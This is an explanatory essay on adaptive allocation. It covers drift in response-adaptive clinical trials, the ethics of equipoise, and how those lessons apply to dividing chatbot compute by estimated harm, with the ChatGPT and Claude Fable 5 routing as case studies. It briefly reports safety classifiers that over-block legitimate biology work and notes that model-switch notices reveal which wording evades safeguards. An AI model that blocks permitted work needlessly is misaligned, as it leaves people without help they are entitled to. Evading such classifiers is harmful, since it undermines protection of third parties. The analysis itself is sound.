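Chance errors in early results tend to shrink as a trial enrols more patients. Drift, a change over time in the patients or in how they respond, can distort the results of a trial of any size. Equal allocation spreads the change evenly across the treatments. An adaptive rule may assign most of the later patients to one treatment, which makes the effects of drift look like effects of that treatment.

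### How healthier patients make a treatment look better

Suppose treatments A and B are equally good. Early in the trial, 40% of patients recover on either one. Later patients are healthier, and 60% recover. The trial splits the first 100 patients equally, and A does slightly better by luck, so the rule gives A to 80 of the next 100.

| | Recovered on A | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 22 of 50 (44%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
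| Next 100 patients | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All 200 | 70 of 130 (54%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |

The later patients did equally well on both treatments, which should weaken the case for A. If the recovery rate had stayed at 40%, A's lead would have shrunk from 8 percentage points to 4.4. Instead it grew to 11, because 62% of A's patients came from the healthier period and only 29% of B's did. The drift added

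20 × (80/130 − 20/70) = 6.6 points.

If allocation had been equal throughout, the two fractions would have been the same and the drift would have added nothing. If patients had become sicker instead, the same allocation would have made A look worse than it was.

The mix of patients does sometimes change during a trial. *Response adaptive designs for binary responses* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2017) cites BATTLE-1, a lung cancer trial that recruited for three years and enrolled more smokers towards the end. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (Chandereng and Chappell, 2019) lists other causes, including new diagnostic methods and hospitals that join late. Chandereng and Chappell add that an investigator could cheat by waiting until a favoured treatment is ahead and then enrolling healthier patients.

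### How far false positives rise

A false positive is a trial that finds a difference between equally good treatments. Researchers usually design the test so that this happens at most 5% of the time. Villar and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients in ten groups of 20, updating the allocation after each group. Patients with a certain biomarker had a 60% chance of success on either treatment, and the others had a 30% chance. Half of the first group had the biomarker, and the table shows the results when that share rose during the trial.

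| Rule | False positives, share stays at 50% | Share rises to 72.5% | Share rises to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| RSIHR | 6.8% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Thompson's rule, gradual version | 7.3% | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| Forward-looking rule | 5.0% | 8.6% | 14.7% |

Drift does the most harm to the rules that shift patients most. RSIHR aims for an equal split when two treatments have equal success rates, so drift has little effect on it in that case.

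Robertson and colleagues report another set of simulations, in which trials had 100 patients and both success rates started at 30% and rose steadily. When the success rates rose by 24 percentage points, the false-positive rate increased from 5% to almost 25% under the forward-looking rule, and from about 9% to almost 15% under the gradual version of Thompson's rule. It stayed just above 5% under RSIHR.

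Villar and colleagues conclude that drift is a serious concern only when it changes the chance of success by more than 25%. If that is a relative change, a starting rate of 30% would have to rise by only about 8 percentage points to reach the threshold, which is where they found that errors became substantial. They also say that researchers need to reanalyse past trials to learn how large trends usually are.

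### What the corrections cost

The randomization test described earlier works for two treatments whatever the shape of the trend, because every simulated trial keeps the real outcomes in their original order and so has the same trend. With this test, the forward-looking rule's false-positive rate stayed below 5% even when success rates rose by 24 points.

The loss of power can be large. In simulated trials of 150 patients, where the two treatments had success rates of 30% and 70%, trials with equal allocation detected the difference 99% of the time. Trials with the forward-looking rule detected it 81% of the time with a standard test and 61% with the randomization test. But the rule gave 87% of patients the better treatment and produced about 22 more successes than equal allocation.

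An analyst can instead adjust for the cause of the drift, if someone has measured it. Villar and colleagues tried this in trials of 200 patients with a control and two new treatments, one of them better than the control. The share of patients with the biomarker again rose from 50% to 95%, and the analysis adjusted for each patient's biomarker.

| Design | Share on the best treatment | Average successes | Chance of detecting the best treatment's benefit |
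|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 33% | 117 | 70% |
| Forward-looking rule | 78% | 135 | 37% |
| Forward-looking rule, control keeps at least a third | 56% | 126 | 77% |

The last design gives up about half the extra successes and detects the benefit more often than equal allocation does. It adapts only the split between the new treatments, so every period of the trial has plenty of control patients for comparison. It also kept false positives near 5% without adjusting for drift. A trial with only two treatments can't be protected this way, because assigning more patients to one means assigning fewer to the other.

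### Allocation and analysis in blocks

Another approach is to change the allocation only between blocks of patients and compare the treatments within each block. All patients in a block face the same odds, so drift affects both treatments equally there. Chandereng and Chappell, who develop a 2003 proposal by Theodore Karrison and colleagues, then average the differences between treatments, giving each block the weight

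n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of patients on each treatment. In the example above, the first block has a weight of 25 and a difference of 8 points, and the second has a weight of 16 and no difference. The weighted average is 4.9 points, compared with 11 when the analyst pools all the patients. What remains is A's early luck.

Small blocks waste patients because everyone in a block may receive the same treatment, and such a block can't be used to compare treatments. Chandereng and Chappell simulated trials of 200 patients with success rates of 25% and 35%, no drift, and allocation based on RSIHR. The trials detected the difference 43% to 46% of the time with two to 20 blocks, but only 20% of the time with 100 blocks of two patients. However, allocation adapts more slowly with large blocks. Trials with two blocks put about 9 more patients on the better treatment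 than on the worse one, while trials with 20 blocks put 16 more.

Analysis by block assumes that a treatment's benefit stays the same while patients' general prospects change. If the benefit also changes, the result is an average over the trial that may not describe any particular period, even with equal allocation.

### The case against adaptive randomization in an epidemic

*Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* (Proschan and Evans, 2020) argues against the whole approach. It gives the example of a 20-patient trial in which nine of the first ten patients get the new treatment and nine of the last ten get the control. Any difference between the treatments could then be due to time. An analyst can compare the treatments within each half, but the variance is then proportional to 1/9 + 1/1, instead of 1/5 + 1/5 with equal allocation, so the trial would need about 2.8 times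 as many patients to be as precise.

Proschan and Evans argue that the extra patients can undo the ethical benefit, since a larger trial may give more people the worse treatment. They expect drift to be most common in infectious diseases, where viruses evolve, standard care improves and vaccines arrive, and in platform trials, which can run for years and add new treatments. They accept the usual advice to start with a burn-in, but would extend it to the entire trial.

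Their arithmetic is correct, but few adaptive trials would change their allocation from 9:1 to 1:9, which takes 180% more patients than equal allocation for the same precision. The example with a 50:50 split followed by 80:20 takes about 22% more, which is still a meaningful increase.

Villar and other statisticians replied in the same journal, as did Chandereng and Chappell. Proschan and Evans answered both letters in 2021. In their review, Robertson and colleagues make the main counterargument, that drift barely affects some adaptive rules, so a verdict on all of them is too broad. They accept that large trends can inflate false positives and that most corrections reduce power. They also note that little work had estimated the size of such trends to inform trials during an epidemic.

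REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, used response-adaptive randomization to test several COVID-19 treatments at once, and adjusted its analysis for the period in which each patient joined. RECOVERY, a large British trial, kept its allocation fixed. *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* simulates the alternative but acknowledges that its model leaves out patient drift. The omission matters because the people catching the virus, the virus and the care all changed during the pandemic.

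*Response Adaptive Randomization* (Viele, 2026) explains how a trial with several treatments can limit the problem. In its example, the first 300 patients are split equally between a control and two new treatments. The next 300 are split 2:1:3, so the control still gets a third and the more promising treatment gets half. That treatment ends up with 60% of its patients from the later period, against 50% for the control. If recovery rates rose by 20 points between the periods, the bias would be 2 points, compared with 6.6 in the two-treatment example. Adding each patient's time period to the statistical model removes the remaining bias if the treatments' benefits stay constant.

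Viele works for a company that designs adaptive trials, but generally avoids adaptive randomization when there are only two treatments. So the two sides disagree more about platform trials than about two-treatment trials. Proschan and Evans point to years of drift in platform trials, while Viele says the control group can measure that drift. The MRC Biostatistics Unit, a British research centre, adds that drift can bias any adaptive trial, even one that never changes the allocation. In a September 2026 editorial, Robertson and colleagues still list drift among the main criticisms, but say that the debate is moving from whether to use these designs to how and when.

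### Which kinds of drift affect prompts

AdaBoN draws new pilot samples for every batch and estimates the gain from them, so its estimates don't go out of date. If the operator replaces the language model overnight, the next morning's pilot samples come from the new one. A rule that uses a trained predictor relies on what was true when someone collected the training data.

Suppose a predictor learned that the model succeeds on 60% of draws for emails and 90% for dose questions. A second draw then adds 0.24 to the chance of an acceptable email and 0.09 to the chance of an acceptable dose answer, so the reward-gain rule ranks the email first. An update raises the success rate on emails to 95% and leaves the dose questions unchanged. A second draw on an email now adds less than 0.05, but the old predictor still ranks the email first.

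A harm predictor can stay accurate after that update, because the severity of a wrong dose doesn't depend on which model wrote it. It is more likely to become inaccurate when the world changes. If a regulator issues a warning about a drug, a question that was routine last month may now be dangerous, even if the wording is identical.

| What changes | Pilot samples for every batch | Trained gain predictor | Trained harm predictor |
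|---|---|---|---|
| The language model | New estimates at once | Estimates out of date | Little effect |
| The mix of familiar prompts | A prompt's share depends on the others in its batch | Estimates still valid, but budget may no longer fit | Same, with more or fewer prompts flagged |
| New kinds of prompt | Depends on the reward model | May fail | May fail |

The middle row can matter even when every estimate is right. In the earlier example, 1% of answers to the dose question are safe. The question has a 9% chance of ending without a safe answer if it gets all 150 spare draws, and a 40% chance if it gets none. If many more difficult emails arrived, they could take some of those draws and raise the chance from 9% towards 40%, even though the question hasn't changed.

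Estimates from pilot samples also depend on a trained component, the reward model. If its training data included no dangerous requests of a certain kind, new samples give the operator an up-to-date estimate of a misleading score.

Drift can also distort comparisons between rules. Suppose an operator applies a new allocation rule to 10% of traffic in the first week and 90% in the second. Each week brings 1,000 dangerous prompts. A model update between the weeks cuts severe failures from 10% to 6%, and the new rule has no effect. Over both weeks, the old rule has 96 failures in 1,000 prompts and the new one has 64, so the new rule appears to prevent a third of severe failures. This is the same problem as in Proschan and Evans's 9:1 trial. A comparison within each week would show no difference between the rules.

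### "False Floors" and unfamiliar categories

Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much unfamiliar prompts affect another kind of allocation, the choice of which model answers each request. Researchers often compare the router that makes this choice with the best single model, and some pick that model from the test results, which an operator can't see in advance. This hindsight makes the single model look safer than any choice the operator could have made, which explains the "false floor" in the paper's title.

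The main test used 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Hindsight understated harm by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points under random splits, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when Bhatti and Vaddina held out whole categories. The table shows rates of harmful answers with categories held out. These rates come from a companion run in which the smallest gap was slightly lower.

| Models available | Single model chosen on the test data | Single model chosen on other categories | Router |
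|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router did worse than the model chosen in hindsight every time, but better than the one an operator could have chosen. However, it was hardly routing, since for almost every set of models it sent all the requests in the unfamiliar categories to one model. Always picking the model with the lowest predicted average harm achieved 98% of the router's gain with two models, and all of it with more.

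When the split was random, the router did choose usefully between models, beating even the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 points. The text of a request helps predict whether a model will answer it harmfully, but much of that information is specific to the request's category. Given one request that a model answered harmfully and one that it didn't, the predictor ranked them correctly 86% of the time under random splits and 65% with categories held out, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictor estimates the chance of a harmful answer, not its severity, so these figures don't measure how well a harm weight would transfer.

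The size of the effect is uncertain. It passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had fixed in advance on only three of seven sets of safety prompts. In their main results, they count an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges does. With the GPT judge alone, the largest gap falls from 11.3 points to 1.2. For pairs of models, holding out categories instead of splitting at random widened the gap by 4.1 points, but by only 1.1 points when the copyright category was excluded. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use software tools, the gap rose from at most 0.4 points to almost 3 when whole groups of tasks were held out. Yet even a perfect router would have reduced harm there by no more than two points, because one model was already very safe.

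### Safeguards that carry over from trials

The control group is the most useful precedent. An operator can always give a random tenth of prompts equal compute and compare them with the rest from the same week. If failures rise in both groups, the prompts or the model have probably changed, but if they rise only under the adaptive rule, its estimates are probably out of date. Damani and colleagues found that equal division lowers reward only slightly on ordinary chat, so the operator gives up little by keeping the group.

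Getting an answer is slow when dangerous prompts are rare. In an earlier example, two rules had severe failure rates of 10% and 5%. With only a tenth of prompts in the equal group, detecting that difference takes about 300 dangerous prompts in that group. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator has to serve about 3 million prompts to collect them. A large chatbot receives that many in minutes, though experts would still have to grade the answers. A smaller operator could use recorded prompts instead, but would have to keep adding new ones to capture the drift.

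Blocks work well with trained predictors because the operator can keep a predictor fixed for a week, compare the groups within that week, and then retrain it on recent prompts. A new block should also start whenever the language model or the reward model changes. Blocks can still be too small. In a week with only ten dangerous prompts, there is a 35% chance that none falls in the equal group, in which case that week adds nothing to the comparison.

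Neither safeguard helps with a danger that has not yet appeared. To prepare for one, the operator can leave a whole category out of the predictor's training data, such as every question about medication, and check how much compute those questions then receive. If the predictor rates them as trivial, the operator has found the weakness before a new kind of dangerous question arrives. A random test set could make the predictor look far safer than it is, because its medication questions would closely resemble the ones in training.

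## Who bears the cost of unequal allocation

Accurate estimates would not settle who should get less compute. Unequal division takes compute from one person's prompt to improve the answer to another's, and a worse answer may hurt someone who never used the chatbot. Medical ethicists have debated a similar question about adaptive trials, where some patients have better odds than others of receiving the better treatment.

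### When a doctor may leave treatment to chance

Doctors owe each patient the best care they can give, so they need a reason to let a random draw choose the treatment. The usual reason is equipoise, which means honest uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* (London, 2018) traces the idea to Charles Fried, who meant the individual investigator's uncertainty. An investigator who has no idea which treatment works better does not knowingly disadvantage anyone by assigning treatments at random.

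Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that Fried's standard was too strict. A few results can change one investigator's opinion long before they would convince other doctors, so trials would have to stop before anyone had learned much from them. London adds that some trials could never start. Many doctors were once convinced that high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant was the best treatment for end-stage breast cancer, while others thought it more likely to do harm. Few were uncertain, but only a trial could settle who was right. Freedman's alternative, clinical equipoise, requires only that competent experts disagree.

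Adaptive trials also raise the question of what happens to equipoise once results begin to arrive. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, distinguishes two readings. On the first, any results that favour one treatment upset equipoise at once, and investigators must give the next patients better odds of receiving it. On the second, equipoise lasts until the evidence is strong enough to change medical practice. If the results so far make it 70% likely that A is better than B, investigators already have a duty to favour A on the first reading, while on the second both treatments remain acceptable as long as some well-informed doctors would still prescribe B.

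### The case for adapting

Supporters of adaptation want more of the trial's own patients to get the better treatment. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, whose author has adapted Thompson's rule for real trials, says Thompson worried about "sacrificing patients" to the worse treatment. Sim reports two later versions of the argument. Christopher Palmer thinks odds of nine to one are better for patients than even odds. Daryl Pullman and Xikui Wang argue that the last patient in a trial with equal allocation has only a 50% chance of getting the better treatment. The first patient after the trial has a much higher chance, although doctors knew almost as much the day before.

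Many volunteers think a trial exists to improve their own health, even after researchers explain that it does not. Ethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* quotes another argument, from Meurer and colleagues, for changing trials to fit this belief. If allocation follows the results, joining a trial really does improve a person's odds.

### Hey and Kimmelman's objection and the replies

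Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, argue that this advantage does not hold in trials of two treatments or in early-phase research. They regard equal allocation as the most efficient scheme, meaning an adaptive trial must recruit more patients to reach an equally reliable answer.

The journal published several commentaries on Hey and Kimmelman's essay. Sim cites one of them, Joffe and Ellenberg's *Commentary on Hey and Kimmelman* (2015), for the point that a larger trial may give more people the worse treatment. Proschan and Evans also made this point.

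Play-the-winner allocation can give more patients the worse treatment than equal allocation does, but only if it is much less efficient. In the earlier example with success rates of 90% and 70%, equal allocation gives 100 of 200 patients the worse treatment. Play-the-winner needs 320 patients for the same precision, but only 80 of them get the worse treatment. That number would exceed 100 only if the trial grew beyond 400 patients, perhaps because of a correction for drift.

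In the adaptive trial, treatment fails for 48 of those 320 people. If equal allocation ended after 200 patients and the next 120 all received the better treatment, treatment would fail for 40 of the first 200 and 12 of the next 120, or 52 in all. So the 320 people do slightly better in the adaptive trial, and the people harmed by the delay are patients outside it.

Marc Buyse warned that the trial may reject the treatment that most of its patients received. Sim cites Jack Lee's commentary for the complaint that equal allocation ignores information relevant to patients' welfare. Donald Berry answered the charge of inefficiency by arguing that a 4:1 split can need fewer patients than a 1:1 split when a trial has to measure both safety and efficacy. Sim replies that this supports using unequal odds, which a trial could fix at the start, but doesn't support changing them as results come in.

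Hey and Kimmelman's conclusion does not extend to every trial with several treatments. London reports apparent agreement that adaptive allocation is less efficient than equal allocation with two treatments, but says it performs very favourably when several treatments share a control group and results arrive soon after treatment. In a later commentary, *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, Hey (2019) finds equipoise easy to reconcile with trials that drop a treatment once it is known to be inferior. Trials that only shift the odds of getting each treatment are harder to defend as a benefit to patients. While experts are still uncertain, Hey argues, nobody has reason to think that a patient gains or loses by getting one treatment instead of the other. On this view, adapting benefits the research system, because researchers can answer their questions with less total burden on patients.

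### Whether adaptation serves each patient or only the total

Sim borrows a distinction from Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz between individual ethics, which means doing what is best for each patient at the moment of treatment, and collective ethics, which means doing what most benefits the group. The argument for allocating patients nine to one is collective, although supporters often present adaptation as a victory for individual ethics. A tenth of patients still get the treatment that looks worse on the trial's results, and the justification is that the other nine-tenths do better.

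The statistician Richard Royall argued that if the evidence is strong enough to oblige a doctor to lower the next patient's odds of getting treatment B, the doctor should simply give that patient A. Sim adds that, by the same logic, patients already taking B should switch to A, and asks why the investigators would not just stop the trial.

London replies to Royall that if a doctor may give a patient B outright because competent experts recommend it, a draw that gives B with a probability of 10% or 40% can't be worse. London then treats the changing odds as a model of an ideal health system. As evidence for A accumulates, some doctors who preferred B change their minds and others wait for more evidence. The odds in the trial match the patient's chance of meeting a doctor who prefers A or one who prefers B.

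Sim finds the first part of this persuasive and accepts that the second reading of equipoise avoids most of the difficulties. But that reading also weakens the original case for adapting. If B is still an acceptable treatment, a patient who gets it has little to complain about, and shifting the odds does that patient little good. A supporter can still say that a treatment with a 70% chance of being better is worth something to the patient, and that seems right. But then the investigators are knowingly trading some patients' interests for knowledge and have to defend the trade by its total results.

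Scott Saxman, a clinical researcher, objects that early patients carry more of the risk. In the Michigan ECMO trial, the first infant had a 50% chance of receiving ECMO and the tenth had a 91% chance. Palmer replies that medicine always treats tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim answers that investigators choose a trial's design and must justify the differences it creates, whereas nobody decides when people fall ill. Telling patients how the odds will change helps only those who are well enough to wait for better ones.

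Still, the first infant would also have had a 50% chance under equal allocation. Early patients in an adaptive trial are no worse off than they would be under equal allocation, which removes the inequality only by lowering later patients' odds. Saxman's objection is therefore strongest for people who think equal treatment matters even when it helps nobody.

Consent is a more practical problem, because patients have to understand that the odds of getting each treatment change, that they may get the disfavoured one anyway, and that the early trend may be wrong. Sim argues that investigators should also update people who have already joined, because they consented based on information that is now out of date. But a patient who learns that their treatment is doing worse may drop out, and staff who know the trend may assess patients differently. Sim also expects adaptation to strengthen the therapeutic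 misconception that Meurer and colleagues hoped to reduce. A volunteer who hears that results influence treatment may conclude that a doctor chose the treatment for them personally.

### What the arguments imply for prompts

Equipoise does little to justify an operator's unequal allocation. Doctors may disagree about which of two treatments is better, but few experts would say that a question about a mother's tablets deserves less compute than an email. Unless the reward model is too poor for extra draws to help, the operator can't claim that the person who gets less compute is no worse off, and has to justify the allocation as a way of sharing scarce compute.

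The operator can apply London's idea of an acceptable treatment by asking whether a competent pharmacist would accept the answers that a dose question usually gets on its smaller allocation. If so, giving other prompts more compute is not unjust to the family. If not, a higher total reward across the batch does not make those answers acceptable.

The reward-gain rule is collective in Sim's sense because it maximises a sum of scores, regardless of whose score rises. Weighting by harm changes how much each failure counts, but the failures are still added up, so neither rule guarantees anything to any particular person.

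Patients in a trial agree to take part, but chatbot users do not normally agree to an allocation rule. The rule would also be hard to explain meaningfully, because under AdaBoN the number of draws one person gets depends on four strangers' prompts. Even a user's informed consent would not cover other people affected by the answer, such as the mother who takes the tablets. Similarly, a developer may request a database migration that corrupts the records of customers who have never heard of the model.

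A trial patient who receives the worse treatment helps show that it is worse, which benefits later patients, but later users usually gain nothing when a prompt gets too little compute. AdaBoN makes new estimates for every batch and carries nothing over. For a poor answer to help anyone else, the operator has to record the allocation, have someone grade the answer, and use the result to improve the allocation rule. The random comparison group described earlier would make this possible, and its members would be much more like trial participants than users of an ordinary adaptive system are.

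Answer quality can also depend on when a user sends a prompt. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* warns in its ethics statement that adjusting to server load can give users answers of different quality for reasons unrelated to their requests. It advises operators who care about equal treatment to take this into account.

Suppose the best answer so far is at the 90th percentile, so a second batch of ten draws would raise it by 3.8 percentile points on average. If the operator counts each second of waiting as half a point and ignores the compute the draws use, the second batch is worth running only if it takes less than about 7.5 seconds. The same question would therefore get the extra draws at a quiet hour, when a batch takes five seconds, but not at a busy hour, when it takes ten. If the gain were in safety, a harm weight of 10 would raise the limit to about 75 seconds, and the dose question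 would get its second batch at either time.

### Whom each rule favours

| Rule | Who tends to gain | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | People with easy prompts, who keep draws they hardly need | People with hard prompts that a few more draws would solve |
| Reward-gain | People whose prompts the model can still improve on | People whose prompts look hopeless after the pilot, and anyone hurt by a rare severe error |
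| Harm-only | People whose prompts look dangerous, including false alarms | People with ordinary prompts, and people whose dangerous prompts look ordinary |
| Harm-times-gain | People with dangerous prompts that more compute can fix | People with ordinary prompts, and people with dangerous prompts that more compute seems unable to fix |

Suppose the operator in the original email and dose example has 100 emails and 100 dose questions, but enough spare compute for only one group. Under the reward-gain rule, the emails get the compute, and the operator returns 20 bad emails and 10 bad dose answers. Under either harm rule, the dose questions get it, and the operator returns 40 bad emails and 5 bad dose answers. The harm rules therefore prevent five bad dose answers but result in 20 more bad emails.

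Apart from the size of the harm weight, a reason to favour harm rules is that the people who lose under them can usually repair the loss with one more request. If they receive a clumsy email, they can see that it is clumsy and ask for another. Under a reward rule, the loss may be a wrong dose, which the user's mother may take and which the user probably can't recognise as wrong, since they had to ask.

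Allocating compute by estimated harm also favours people who can describe what is at stake. A user who writes that the question concerns their mother's heart tablets may get more compute than one who types only the drug's name and a number. Once users notice this, some will invent an emergency for an ordinary request, and honest users will lose compute to them.

### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

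OpenAI's routing of distressed users to reasoning models is a real example of allocating compute by estimated harm. When it announced the plan on September 2, 2025, OpenAI justified it by saying that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better.

Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test covering "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025), a broader category than the announcement's example of acute distress. ChatGPT could switch models for a single message and then switch back, and it would name the active model if the user asked. It switched to either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations, so a sensitive message did not necessarily get more compute.

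The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in one user's tests, ChatGPT sent harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model. Questions about ChatGPT's persona also triggered the switch. Critics objected that OpenAI did not tell people when or why it rerouted them. Some found the system patronising and thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting adults. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o, an earlier model, and complained that GPT-5 was cold. For them, switching models mid-conversation took away the one they had chosen, whether or not the answer improved.

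OpenAI reported large improvements in its handling of such conversations that October. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on deliberately difficult tests, using AI graders. The figures are the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Type of conversation | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
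| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

Both columns measure the default model, so these results do not show that routing helped. If anything, they weaken the case for it. When the default model breaks policy on 73% of difficult conversations about psychosis or mania, a safer model can prevent many bad answers. When that rate is 7%, a safer model can prevent far fewer, but people whose harmless messages trigger the switch lose their chosen model just as often. An operator who allocates by harm alone would not notice the difference, because the conversations are as serious as before.

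These reports date from autumn 2025 and may not describe how ChatGPT routes messages now. A more recent test examined another safeguard from the same September announcement, alerts sent to parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. If a routing system missed messages in the same way, the people it was meant to protect and the parents who relied on it would suffer the consequences without knowing it had failed.

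### Claude Fable 5 and the switch to a weaker model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used harm estimates to move requests in the opposite direction, to a less capable model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate AI classifiers checked requests for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic, requests they flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities went to Claude Opus 4.8.

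The two policies are consistent because they address different harms. A stronger model reduces the harm to a person in distress, who may suffer from a bad answer, but increases the harm from someone planning a cyberattack, who does more damage with a good one. Under the harm-times-gain rule, the safety gain from a stronger model is negative for the attacker's request. The operator therefore can't decide from the harm weight alone whether to send a prompt to a stronger or weaker model.

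| | ChatGPT's routing, autumn 2025 | Fable 5's fallback, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Sensitive or emotional messages | Possible misuse, mainly in hacking, biology, copying the model and some AI development |
| Destination | A reasoning model or a specialised GPT-5 | A less capable Claude model |
| Whom it mainly protects | The user | People whom the user might harm |
| Disclosure | The active model's name, if the user asks | A notice and a label on the answer |
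| User's choice | The system can override the chosen model | The user can turn switching off, but a flagged request then stops |

Fable 5's safeguards mostly burden people with legitimate work in the restricted fields. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but at first they covered most requests about biology and chemistry. Suppose one user in 50 is a biologist, everyone has the same number of sessions, and 90% of the biologists' sessions trigger the safeguards. Those sessions are only 1.8% of the total, but the biologists lose most of the help they wanted. WinBuzzer (2026) makes a similar point about people who test the limits of frontier models. Anthropic planned to exempt only a small number of biology researchers through a trusted access programme.

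Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. A new classifier blocked one reported way around the safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier and says it now triggers on far fewer harmless requests.

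Fable 5 also limited help with building highly capable AI, and a separate dispute arose because users could not at first see when that limit applied. WinBuzzer points out that hidden limits can lead both users and people comparing models to mistake a safeguard for the model's ordinary behaviour. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic quickly agreed to notify users in these cases too.

Disclosing a model switch helps any users who are attackers, because the notice shows them which wording to change. Anthropic accepts this risk, and its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* even advises users that editing the earlier message often helps. OpenAI had less reason to avoid an automatic notice, since people in distress are not usually trying to defeat the system. If OpenAI worried that a notice would upset someone at a bad moment, it could use a plain label naming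 the model, which would disclose the switch without announcing a judgement about the user's state of mind.

According to the help page, Anthropic also charges users for requests that its biology, copying and AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and Anthropic says these classifiers had the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026. Even so, a biologist with a harmless question can pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the biologist didn't write may trigger the block.

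## Rules that combine harm, gain and a guaranteed minimum

A guaranteed minimum number of samples per prompt protects people whose prompts the operator has misjudged, but it leaves fewer samples for the prompts that seem to need them most. A small invented batch of prompts can show how large both effects are.

### Five rules on one batch

Suppose an operator has 40 samples to divide among four prompts and must draw at least one for each.

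| Prompt | Chance that a sample is acceptable | Harm weight |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a landlord | 0.30 | 1 |
| Summary of a letter | 0.10 | 1 |
| Dose question | 0.05 | 50 |
| Question about combining two rare drugs | 0.001 | 50 |

Assume that the operator knows these success rates, that samples are independent, and that the reward model always recognises an acceptable answer. After n samples, a prompt with success rate p still has no acceptable answer with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten samples each, the expected number of failures is

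0.70¹⁰ + 0.90¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰ + 0.999¹⁰ = 0.03 + 0.35 + 0.60 + 0.99 = 1.97.

Multiplying each term by its harm weight gives 0.03 + 0.35 + 29.94 + 49.50, or 79.8. The table shows the same calculation for four other rules. The last rule guarantees five samples per prompt and allocates the rest by harm times gain.

| Rule | Email | Summary | Dose | Rare drugs | Expected failures | Harm-weighted failures |
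|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.97 | 79.8 |
| Reward gain | 8 | 15 | 16 | 1 | 1.70 | 72.2 |
| Harm only | 1 | 1 | 19 | 19 | 2.96 | 69.5 |
| Harm times gain | 1 | 1 | 37 | 1 | 2.75 | 59.0 |
| Floor of 5, then harm times gain | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.03 | 64.4 |

The reward-gain rule gives the dose question 16 samples, more than equal division does, because the gain from each extra sample shrinks slowly when the success rate is low. It also does better than equal division on both totals. Ignoring harm is therefore less dangerous than it sounds if the operator knows the success rates, at least for a prompt that the model can sometimes answer well.

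The harm-only rule gives the two medical questions the same number of samples because their weights are equal. The 19 samples for the rare-drug question lower its chance of failure only from 99.9% to 98.1%. The harm-times-gain rule moves 18 of those samples to the dose question, which lowers that question's chance of failure from 38% to 15%.

The floor adds 5.3 to the harm-weighted total. Most people in the batch gain from it, since the email's chance of failure drops from 70% to 17% and the summary's from 90% to 59%. But lowering those risks raises the dose question's chance of failure from 15% to 28%, and the person who asked it could be hurt most.

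No allocation rule helps much with the rare-drug question. It accounts for about 50 of the 59 harm-weighted failures under harm times gain, and even spending all 40 samples on it would give only a 4% chance of an acceptable answer. A 90% chance would take about 2,300 samples. The operator should have the system decline to answer or pass the question to a pharmacist. If that avoids the harm, the total falls from 59.0 to 9.1, a far larger improvement than any change in allocation achieves.

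### When an estimate is wrong

Suppose the operator has made one mistake. The harm predictor might have taken a hospital's medication instructions in the letter for routine paperwork, when the summary's true weight is 50. Or the model's success rate with rare drugs might be 5%, not the 0.1% the operator assumes. The operator doesn't know about the mistake, so the allocations stay the same. The table shows the harm-weighted failures.

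| Rule | Estimates correct | Summary's weight is really 50 | Rare-drug success rate is really 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 79.8 | 96.9 | 60.3 |
| Reward gain | 72.2 | 82.3 | 69.8 |
| Harm only | 69.5 | 113.6 | 39.3 |
| Harm times gain | 59.0 | 103.1 | 56.6 |
| Floor of 5, then harm times gain | 64.4 | 93.3 | 53.3 |

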